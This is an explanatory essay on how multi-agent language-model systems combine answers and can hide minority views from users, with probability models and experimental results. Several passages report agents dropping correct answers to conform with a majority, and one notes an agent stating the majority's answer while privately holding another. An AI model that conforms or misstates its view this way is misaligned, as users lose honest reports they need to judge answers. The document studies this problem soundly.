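# Whether consensus among language-model agents hides minority answers from the user

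## How several agents produce one answer

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Many AI systems now use this by putting one question to several runs of a model, or to several models, and combining the results into one reply. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on the same task. The combined reply is often better than a single run's, but the reader often cannot tell whether the agents disagreed.

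Researchers use the word "agent" in several senses. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, reserve it for a model that plans, uses tools and keeps a memory between steps. In a looser sense that fits more systems, an agent is one run of a language model with its own instructions and context (the text it works from), whether it answers alone or in a group. Aggregation turns several agents' answers into one. The answer distribution lists each answer and how many agents gave it. If three agents give one answer and two give another, the second is a minority answer, which may be right or wrong.

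Some multi-agent systems mostly divide labour among the agents. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a root agent that gives each subagent a bounded piece of a larger job and then writes up the result. Subagents that look into different things have little occasion to disagree, so hidden disagreement becomes a problem mainly when several agents work on the same question.

In a hypothetical case, a patient asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, and a system puts the question to five agents. In the first round, before seeing one another's answers, three agents answer "safe" and two answer "not safe". The agents then read and discuss each other's reasoning. At the end all five answer "safe", and the patient sees only that word.

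### Four ways to combine answers

The simplest method is to let the agents answer independently and return the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of voting over samples at Google in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, drew 40 outputs for each question, extracted the final answer from each with a parser, and returned the most frequent one. The idea is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays.

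If *n*ₐ of the *n* agents gave answer *a*, the vote returns the *a* with the largest *n*ₐ, but not *n*ₐ/*n*, the share of agents who gave that answer. This omits useful information, because Wang and colleagues found that the share tracks accuracy closely, and they suggested using a low share as a sign that the model is uncertain. The first-round answers to the drug question split 3 to 2, and a vote on them would return "safe", just as it would if all five agents had agreed.

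Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced an arrangement in which agents discuss their answers, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers alone. The system then adds the other agents' responses to each agent's context, asks for an updated answer, and repeats this for some number of rounds. In one example, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers 225 and the other answers 595, which is correct. After reading the other agent's solution, the first agent changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

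Du and colleagues found that two rounds of debate among three agents raised the accuracy of a 2023 version of ChatGPT on arithmetic problems from 67.0% to 81.8%, while a majority vote among three agents reached 69.0%. They described the agents as fairly "agreeable". Groups almost always converged on one answer, and sometimes the agents confidently affirmed a wrong one.

Discussion needs a stopping rule, and the rule decides how long a minority answer stays in play. Kaesberg and colleagues compared three levels of agreement: more than half the agents, more than 66%, or all of them. A newer proposal comes from Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*. They measure how spread out the answers are with Shannon entropy,

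H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents on answer *i*. H is zero when everyone agrees and largest when the agents spread evenly over the options. The discussion stops once H falls below a threshold, θ = H_max(1 − e^(−0.14*n*)), for *n* agents, and the system returns the answer with the most support.

For the drug question, with five agents and two options, the threshold is about 0.50. A 3-to-2 split has an entropy of 0.97, so the agents would continue their discussion. With four options, the threshold would rise to about 1.01, and the same split would end the discussion with the majority's answer. Whether two dissenting agents get another round can therefore depend on the number of options. Although entropy measures disagreement directly, the method uses it only to decide whether to continue the discussion.

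A judge is a separate model that reads the agents' arguments and picks an answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an early version by Liang and colleagues, in which one side argued for a position, the other argued against it, and a judge decided after at most five rounds. A judge gives the debate a clear ending, but it also decides alone, so any bias it has, such as a bias towards the first answer in the list, carries into the result.

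The judge's instructions determine how much the number of supporters matters. Bilgin and colleagues had their judge score each argument from 0 to 5 on eight qualities, such as factual grounding and the handling of counterarguments, and then averaged the scores of the agents behind each answer, so having more supporters didn't in itself raise an answer's score. If the two cautious agents in the drug case each scored 34 out of 40 and the other three each scored 30, "not safe" would rank first. It would have to rank first in two successive rounds to be chosen; otherwise the system falls back on a majority rule. A judge can select a minority answer this way, but then the user never hears the majority's view.

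Advice and other open-ended replies rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers is of little use. Instead, a synthesizer, which is a model that reads the agents' answers, can write a new one. This arrangement goes back to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. They stacked agents in layers, where each agent reads everything the previous layer wrote, and had one model write the final reply. In their prompt, they told the synthesizer that some of the responses may be wrong and asked for "a single, high-quality response", but did not ask it to report where the responses conflict.

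Their system of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based grader compares replies to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own. GPT-4o, then the best single model, scored 57.5%. Writing a new reply also clearly beat having a model pick one of the existing replies. But the benchmark does not measure whether the final reply tells the reader that the agents disagreed. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reuses the prompt as a baseline, adapted so that the synthesizer returns one block of reasoning and one answer. The synthesizer may side with one of the responses or use their reasoning to reach a better answer, so the user can get an answer that no agent gave.

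### What one set of prompts leaves out

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of group discussions among language-model agents and printed their prompts. In the standard set-up, each agent answers alone in the first round and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. From the second round on, agents see the others' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and either keep or change their own answer. Discussions last at most five rounds.

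Two more models turn the agents' answers into one output. The researchers instruct a "strict consensus judge" to compare the agents' current answers and declare consensus only when all of them mean the same thing. Spelling variants and abbreviations count as the same answer, but different dates and partial overlaps do not. If the agents agree, the judge returns "the shortest clean canonical answer". If the rounds run out without consensus, a moderator reads the answers from all rounds and chooses the most likely one. The moderator must end with "the final answer only and a confidence score from 0 to 100".

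The moderator runs only when the agents have failed to agree, but its output format has no field for the disagreement. The output omits the competing answers, the number of agents behind each, and their reasons. It does include a confidence score, but a 60 could stand for a sharp 3-to-2 split or for five agents who were all lukewarm. Such scores also don't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Pitre and colleagues found that agents' confidence in the final round averaged 93.1 in runs that ended correctly and 89.3 in runs that ended incorrectly.

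The consensus judge also loses the history of the discussion. Its input is the current answers, so it treats a group that agreed at once the same as one that started at 3 to 2. In the same experiments, discussions that ended after one round were right 82.1% of the time, and those that took longer were right 46.4% of the time. Much of that gap probably comes from harder questions taking longer, and the figures don't show that discussion made the answers worse. Whatever the cause, a patient would have reason to trust a quick "safe" more than a slow one, but the output does not distinguish them.

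The researchers needed only one short string because they were scoring answers against a benchmark's answer key. They also logged every agent's answer in every round. Users of a product with the same output format would not see the disagreement, even if the product's logs were just as complete.

### Where a dissenting answer can disappear

A minority answer can disappear when an agent stops stating it during discussion, when aggregation drops it, or when the interface does not show it.

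In the drug case, the two first-round warnings disappear during discussion. All five agents agree by the time the system combines their answers, so even an accurate report of "five of five agents" would leave the patient unaware of the warnings. If the system had voted on the first-round answers instead, the warnings would have been lost in the vote. The system might also have recorded the 3 to 2 split with reasons, and the app might have shown only the final answer. Fixing the problem at one of these points does not fix it at the others. For example, a screen that shows the final split will show 5 to 0 if the minority agents have already switched to the majority answer.

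Pitre and colleagues classified what went wrong in 3,211 failed discussions and found cases of the first two kinds. In 153 of them, the agents appeared to converge without having resolved a real conflict. In 219, the final selection step output the wrong answer despite what the agents had supplied. These counts cover only failed discussions, so they are of little help in estimating how common either problem is overall.

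xAI's *Multi Agent*, a documentation page last updated in November 2026, describes a system in which four or sixteen agents discuss a query and a leader agent writes the answer. By default, the user receives only the leader's answer and its tool calls, such as web searches. A developer can turn on an option to include the other agents' reasoning and outputs, but they arrive encrypted. xAI says the default keeps the response "clean and focused".

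Discussion should eliminate some answers. Suppose one of the three agents that answered "safe" points out that the two cautious agents have confused a drug with another of a similar name. They check, find that this is true, and withdraw the warning. They had a good reason to change their answer, as in the move from 225 gems to 595. Now suppose that nobody offers an argument against the warning, but the two agents switch after seeing that the other three disagree. Both discussions end at 5 to 0 and the patient reads the same word, so telling them apart requires the first-round answers and the reasons for each change.

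### The case for returning one answer

Developers have good reasons to return one answer, starting with accuracy. Combining answers often beats a single agent, sometimes by a lot. In tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, a small Llama 3 model that reasoned step by step scored 29.5% on a set of murder mysteries, while groups of three agents that discussed and then voted averaged 54.8%. The gain depends on the decision rule and the task. Groups that had to reach consensus scored only 28.4% on the mysteries but did better than the voting groups on tests of knowledge. Sometimes there is no gain. When Bilgin and colleagues gave agents questions about legal contracts, GPT-5-mini scored 83.4% alone and at best 80.6% in a group of three.

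Ending the discussion once the agents agree also saves time and money. Kaesberg and colleagues report that consensus rules needed 1.42 rounds on average and voting rules 3.38. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because their design did not allow a vote until three rounds had passed. Still, exploring every objection would be slow, and most questions do not need it.

Readers also have limited time. Someone who asks about two drugs wants to know whether to take them together, and few people would read sixteen agents' arguments to find out. A short note of the split would add only a few words, but it can also mislead when the minority is wrong. A patient who sees that two out of five agents warned against a harmless combination might skip a medicine they need.

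## What a single answer leaves out, in theory

How much a 3-to-2 split should worry the patient depends on how often each agent is right and on whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes. The usual starting point is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct. The theorem assumes competence, meaning that each voter picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, and *p* is above 1/2. It also assumes independence: whether one voter gets the question right has no bearing on whether another does. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is then

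Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) counts the ways to choose which *k* voters are right. This chance rises with *n* and approaches 1. For agents that are each right 70% of the time, it is 78.4% with three agents, 83.7% with five and 93.8% with thirteen. If *p* is below 1/2, the theorem runs in reverse, and adding agents makes the majority worse.

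### What the split adds

The theorem describes the majority's average record over many questions. On a single question the system also has the split, which gives a sharper estimate. Suppose that *h* agents answer "safe" and *k* answer "not safe". If the drugs are in fact safe together, the probability of exactly these votes is *p*^*h* (1 − *p*)^*k*. If they are not, it is (1 − *p*)^*h* *p*^*k*. When both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the odds that "safe" is right are the first probability divided by the second:

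odds = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*h* − *k*)

Each dissenting vote cancels one majority vote, and only the surplus counts. For five independent agents with *p* = 0.7, each surplus vote multiplies the odds by 7/3:

| First-round split | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70.0% |

A patient who sees only the word "safe" has to rely on the average accuracy of 83.7%, which is too low for a unanimous vote and too high for a narrow one. The most common split, 3 to 2, is also the least reliable. Four of the votes cancel out, so the majority's answer is only as likely to be right as one agent's answer.

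Under the formula, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin in votes, not on the size of the group or the majority's percentage. List's *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* traces this result back to Condorcet. A vote of 51 to 50 is as good as a vote of 3 to 2. With 60% agreement, the majority has a 70% chance of being right if it is 3 agents out of 5, but a 99.98% chance if it is 30 out of 50. An app that shows "60% of agents agree" without the number of agents therefore leaves out most of what the user needs to judge the answer.

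This only works if the user already knows how accurate the agents are. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson initially treat all possible accuracies as equally likely and update on the vote itself, which makes the size of the group matter again. Intuitively, 101 voters who split 51 to 50 look much like people guessing at random, whereas five who split 3 to 2 could easily be quite accurate.

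The starting odds matter too. If only one pair of drugs in twenty is dangerous, a 3-to-2 vote for "not safe" still leaves an 89% chance that the pair is safe.

### Good groups disagree often

In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider the theorem from the user's side. Adding advisers makes a correct majority more likely, but it also raises the chance that at least one adviser dissents. Both probabilities approach 1, and the question is which does so faster.

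It is easiest to compare how quickly the exceptions die out. Nobody dissents if all *n* agents are right or all are wrong, which has probability *p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*. For large *n* the first term dominates, so unanimity becomes rare at the rate *p*^*n*. For the majority to be wrong, at least half the agents must be wrong. Any one pattern of votes like that has probability at most (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2), and there are at most 2^*n* patterns, so the chance of a wrong majority is at most

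2^*n* (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2) = (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))^*n*.

This is an upper bound, but the true probability shrinks at the same exponential rate. The probability of no dissent therefore shrinks faster than this one when *p* is smaller than 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Squaring both sides gives *p*² < 4*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* < 4/5.

At *p* = 0.7, five agents produce a correct majority on 83.7% of questions and at least one dissenter on 83.0%. With seven agents the figures are 87.4% and 91.7%, so dissent is now more common than a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues mostly use a stricter definition of visible dissent, which requires at least two agents on each side. Under that definition, dissent does not become more common than a correct majority until there are 14 agents, but the boundary is still *p* = 4/5. Above the boundary, dissent never becomes the more common of the two, though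 it still occurs often. Seven agents that are each 90% accurate disagree on 52% of questions, while their majority is right on 99.7%.

So a visible split does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong, but it is still evidence about whether the majority is correct. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a group of 14 with *p* = 0.7 has a correct majority 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A user is therefore right to be more cautious after a narrow vote, though experiments are needed to show whether real users respond this way.

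The 4/5 figure would be a poor rule of thumb for a product, because *p* is the accuracy on one question, not a benchmark average. If half the questions have *p* = 0.51 and half have *p* = 0.89, the average is again 0.7, but with 14 agents a correct majority is now more likely than a split (76.5% versus 73.2%).

### When agents make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the agents make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the five agents answer independently, as before, only half the time. The other half of the time they all give the same answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same web page, and that answer is right with probability 0.7. A correct 5-to-0 vote then has probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7^5 = 0.434, and a wrong one has probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3^5 = 0.151. A unanimous vote is now right only 74% of the time, down from 98.6% when the agents always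 answer independently.

A divided vote can only come from the half of cases in which the agents answer independently, so the majority's chance of being right stays at 70% for a 3 to 2 vote and 92.7% for a 4 to 1 vote. In this example, a lone dissenter makes the majority answer more credible, because it rules out the possibility that all five agents were repeating one source.

Running a single model repeatedly does not avoid the problem, even though the runs can be independent for a fixed question because the system samples each one afresh. A model that is right on 70% of questions may be right nearly every time on some and wrong nearly every time on others. On the questions it usually gets wrong, more runs only strengthen the wrong majority, and no one can tell from the votes that it is wrong.

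Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of it probably reflects wrong options that would tempt anyone, but shared errors make the agents' agreement weaker evidence for the user whatever the cause.

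In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested how shared errors affect votes. They asked five open models yes-or-no and true-or-false questions, drew 25 answers from each, and tried five ways of combining the answers, including a plain majority and votes weighted by stated confidence. No method consistently beat a single answer. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, single answers were right 10% to 28% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would have scored 50%, so Condorcet's competence assumption fails there as well.

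The same researchers also found that on 53% of the maths problems that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer. To check whether shared knowledge was the whole explanation, they gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations of up to 0.35. The voting tests used only open models and at most 100 questions per benchmark, so on their own they are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

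Stronger models, however, show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. A standard formula converts *n* judges with average error correlation ρ into an effective number of independent ones:

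*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For these three judges it gives about 1.4. (The number measures how much independent information the votes contain. It does not predict how accurate the majority will be.)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and got 2.2 effective votes. In a real counterpart to the 74% example, the models were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators on whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators often disagree about such items, so a few of the models' mistakes may be defensible.

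Whether a more varied panel would fix this is less clear. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models are both wrong about a claim as

*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two agents that are each wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong 15.3% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 brings this down to 13.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but lowering each error rate to 20% brings it down to 8.8%. In one of their tests, which read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely moved, from 9.8% to 8.9%.

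Voting did better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where one strong model wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem and agreement among different models determined which to keep. This method beat a majority vote over one model's own samples on every benchmark, and the paper attributes the gain to errors that the models did not share. Theory is compatible with both results. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's independence assumption with more defensible ones and conclude that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

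### Right answers that lose the vote

Shared errors limit how accurate any vote can be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on a set of maths problems and found that every model failed on the same 5.2% of them. No method that picks one of the models' answers could score above 94.8% on this set, although a synthesizer that writes a new answer might.

Often, though, some agent has the right answer and the vote discards it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. So on about 14% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer but the vote would not have given it to the user. That figure somewhat overstates what the models know, because one of 15 models will sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

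A system might try to find these answers automatically. One method for human crowds, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Most people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the few who know that it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, and the rule selects it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried this with language models. On Humanity's Last Exam, doing the opposite of what the rule recommends was right 80% of the time, but on the other benchmarks it did about as well as chance. A system can't rely on such an inconsistent signal to decide when to side with the minority, but the reasons behind the minority answer might help somebody who can read them decide.

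### Agreement after a discussion

The odds formula applies only to votes that the agents cast separately, which in practice means first-round answers. Suppose the agents switch to whichever answer is ahead during discussion. Every discussion then ends at 5 to 0, and the final vote shows only which answer won the first round. With five independent agents at *p* = 0.7, that answer is right 83.7% of the time, not the 98.6% that the formula gives for a 5 to 0 vote. For the patient whose agents began at 3 to 2, the figure is still 70%. An agent may also state the majority's answer while giving a different one in private, in which case the 5 to 0 vote also miscounts the agents' answers.

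Discussion can also lead models into mistakes. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small open models (at most 9 billion parameters) that discussed factual claims, and some groups confidently agreed on false ones. Larger models may behave differently.

On the other hand, discussion can produce better answers than any vote on the first round. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models groups that talk before they vote. A plain vote overcounts evidence that many voters share, and it misses conclusions that require combining two voters' evidence. In the drug case, if one agent knows that the first drug slows the liver and another knows that the liver clears the second drug, each may miss the danger alone. Deliberation reduces both problems, and in the model it usually helps, with four systematic exceptions.

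A 5-to-0 vote after discussion may therefore deserve more trust than the first-round split suggests, or hardly any more.

### Acting on an unlikely answer

Even when the majority is probably right, the minority answer can change what the user should do. Suppose a $200 blood test would reliably show whether the two drugs are dangerous for this patient, and a missed interaction would cost $5,000 in hospital care. These figures are invented, but decisions like this are common. The test is worth its price if the chance of danger is above 4% ($200/$5,000).

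With five independent agents at *p* = 0.7 and even starting odds, a 5-to-0 vote for "safe" leaves a 1.4% chance of danger, and skipping the test has an expected cost of $71. A 4-to-1 vote leaves a 7.3% chance, and the expected cost rises to $365. "Safe" is by far the more likely answer in both cases, but the single warning raises the risk enough that the patient should take the test after the 4-to-1 vote and skip it after the 5-to-0 vote.

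Showing the split can also save money, because a patient who sees only "safe" and knows the system is right 83.7% of the time would have to take the test every time.

Sasahara and colleagues recommend that a system keep a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when it presents one reconciled answer. But with enough agents, there will nearly always be a warning. If sixteen agents are each 90% accurate, at least one will wrongly warn about a harmless combination 81% of the time. A patient who takes the test after every warning would pay for many needless tests, so the system has to consider how many agents gave the warning.

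These calculations need the probability that each answer is right, which is not the same as its share of the vote. With the independent agents above, an answer that gets four votes out of five has a 92.7% chance of being right, not 80%. If the agents share errors, the chance can be much lower. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each question in each run. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

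In Ding's data, agreement correlated with correctness in every setting, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the 48% will not carry over to current models. To learn how reliable a 4-to-1 vote is, a developer would have to check past votes against known answers in the same field. That reliability can change the patient's decision. In the example where the agents share one answer half the time, a 5-to-0 vote for "safe" leaves a 26% chance of danger, so the test is still worth taking.

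### Questions with no single correct answer

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether two drugs interact. Whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre is mostly not that kind of question, so if five agents split 3 to 2 on it, nobody can calculate the probability that the majority is right. The user can learn from the split and the reasons on each side, but not from a plain "yes", that the answer depends on how one weighs cleaner air against the cost to people who have to drive.

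Sasahara and colleagues worry that a system that answers millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement from a great many people when it treats a contested issue as settled. They argue that deciding which questions have a correct answer is a matter of governance, and that nobody should leave it to an AI system alone.

Still, a split among agents doesn't measure public opinion. Models with similar training may all agree on something that divides the public, and a 5-to-0 vote would then misrepresent the debate. This can happen even with questions that look factual. The annotators behind Kohli's data often disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another, and earlier research had found that such disagreement is systematic, not just carelessness. For those items, the share of people who gave each label is itself worth reporting, and it can't be worked out from the answers of nine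 models that all choose the same label.

Many practical questions depend on both facts and personal values. Five agents might agree that a combination of drugs slightly raises the risk of bleeding but disagree about whether the pain relief is worth that risk. More accurate agents would not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how much the patient minds the pain and fears the bleeding.

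## Experiments in which agents give up correct answers

When five agents end a discussion in unanimous agreement, the group may have found a good argument, or the minority may have just given in. To learn which happens more often, researchers give agents questions with known correct answers and record each agent's answer in every round. They count how many changes go from wrong to right and how many go from right to wrong.

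### Minorities that yield to majorities

In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave a mathematical reason to expect minorities to yield. In their model, an agent reads a question *x* and the responses *z*₁ to *z*ₙ from the previous round, and infers which underlying idea θ they express. For the drug question, θ might be "the liver clears both drugs safely". The weight that the agent puts on each idea is proportional to

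P(θ) P(*x* | θ) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ).

The first two factors represent what the agent would believe on its own, and each response adds another factor. If each "safe" response is twice as likely when the drugs are safe as when they are not, three of them multiply the odds of "safe" by 8, and ten by 1,024. Estornell and Liu proved that with enough similar responses, the repeated idea alone determines the agent's next answer regardless of the question, an effect they call the "tyranny of the majority".

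This is the same odds formula as for a vote, so an agent that reasons this way gives too much weight to any mistake several others share.

To test whether real models behave like this, Estornell and Liu showed them 11 responses, some of which gave an answer the researchers had picked at random. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely a model was to repeat it. But the models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and others of that time) are now obsolete, and the researchers arranged the majorities themselves.

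In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) let majorities form on their own. They tested ten three-agent combinations of GPT-4o-mini, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and the still weaker Mistral-7B. The agents first answered common-sense questions, exam questions and school maths problems alone, then debated for two rounds. The researchers compared majority votes taken before and after the debate.

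Ten groups of agents each debated three sets of questions, and debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on the common-sense questions. The largest loss was on the exam questions, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every set, even though the stronger model had the majority. However, a group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on the exam questions and 3.4 on the maths questions. Many of the other changes were within the margin of error.

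When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Some kept a correct answer through the first round of debate and dropped it in the second. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents to maximise a payoff they would earn for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the changes from right to wrong and often increased them.

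An agent that finds itself alone has some reason to doubt its answer, so yielding to a majority is not a mistake in itself, but these agents' changes made things worse on balance. However, the experiment had no group of agents that reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway.

### Debate compared with a second try alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna added that comparison in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026). They ran ten identical agents for three rounds in each of three versions. In the debate version, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction version, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the third version, which controlled for the effect of a longer prompt, each agent saw other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. In all three, the group's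 answer was the most common answer after the last round.

| Questions and model | One agent, one try | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard maths, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Hard maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
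| Hard exams, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard exams, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

In every comparison, agents that retried alone (self-correction) were more accurate than agents that debated, although for Llama the difference could be chance. Debate often improved considerably on a single attempt. It more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems, but self-correction raised it slightly more. Agents also usually gained more from reading reasoning about unrelated problems than from reading other agents' reasoning about the problem they were solving. The unrelated reasoning was coherent, so they may have picked up useful methods from it. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction.

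The agreement figures are the most worrying for a user, who would put more trust in the less accurate group if they saw only the final splits. On the exam questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen agents backed the leading answer after a debate, and the group was right 60.7% of the time. After self-correction, 81.7% backed it and the group was right 66.7% of the time.

Ministral's agents failed differently. On the maths problems, they dropped a correct answer 70.0% of the time after seeing the others' reasoning, but agreement was also lower with debate (42.3%) than with self-correction (55.2%). If they had been conforming to the majority, agreement would have risen. The longer prompt probably confused them, since unrelated reasoning also cut their accuracy well below what they achieved alone.

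All three models are small, and every row except Qwen's maths is based on only 100 questions, so these results may not carry over to the best current systems.

### Small biases that grow

Agents can also pull one another towards an answer when no answer is correct. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asked groups of agents to choose between the letters O and I, or to divide jobs such as security and catering between Jane and John. Nothing in the questions favours either choice, so firm agreement on one must come from a bias.

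Okawa explains the agreement with a model that physicists use for magnets. Let *m* be the share of agents on one option minus the share on the other. In a large group, each round changes it to

*m*(next) = tanh[(*Jm* + *h*) / *T*],

where *J* is how strongly agents follow one another, *h* is their own bias and *T* is the randomness of their answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

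Suppose *T* is 1, *h* is 0.05 and the first-round answers split 52.5% to 47.5%. If *J* is 0.5, the group settles near 55% to 45%. If *J* is 2, the majority's share rises to 57%, 67%, 81%, 93% and then 97% over five rounds. When *J*/*T* is above 1, almost any bias grows into near-unanimity. In groups of three to ten agents, the change around this point is more gradual.

Okawa controlled the randomness through the sampling temperature, which sets how varied a model's output is. At low temperatures, groups locked into a biased answer within a round or two. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that built stock portfolios converged on American shares, which hurt their returns relative to the world market. Higher temperatures weakened the effect in Okawa's tests, but raising the temperature does not always help. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, their Qwen agents gave more varied initial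 answers to the maths problems but then followed the majority slightly more often.

Mixing models also made groups less sensitive to the bias. As Okawa varied the bias, the final *m* ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three copies of one model and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups often did badly, but the two results are compatible. A mixed group can resist a shared bias and still lose accuracy, because a weaker member brings more wrong answers for the others to adopt.

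### How much of this is conformity?

Agents might change their answers because the others persuaded them, because they followed the majority without a reason, or because they would have answered differently on a second try anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone and disagreed on 1,048 of them. On nearly all of those, the researchers asked each agent for a second answer in three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

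This gave 5,200 cases, each pairing one agent with one question. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer when asked again without seeing any other agent's response. Hao and colleagues counted an agent as conforming only if it kept its answer when asked again alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing the other agents' answers without their reasoning. If it switched only after seeing the reasoning, the reasoning had presumably persuaded it.

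| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When asked again alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing the others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

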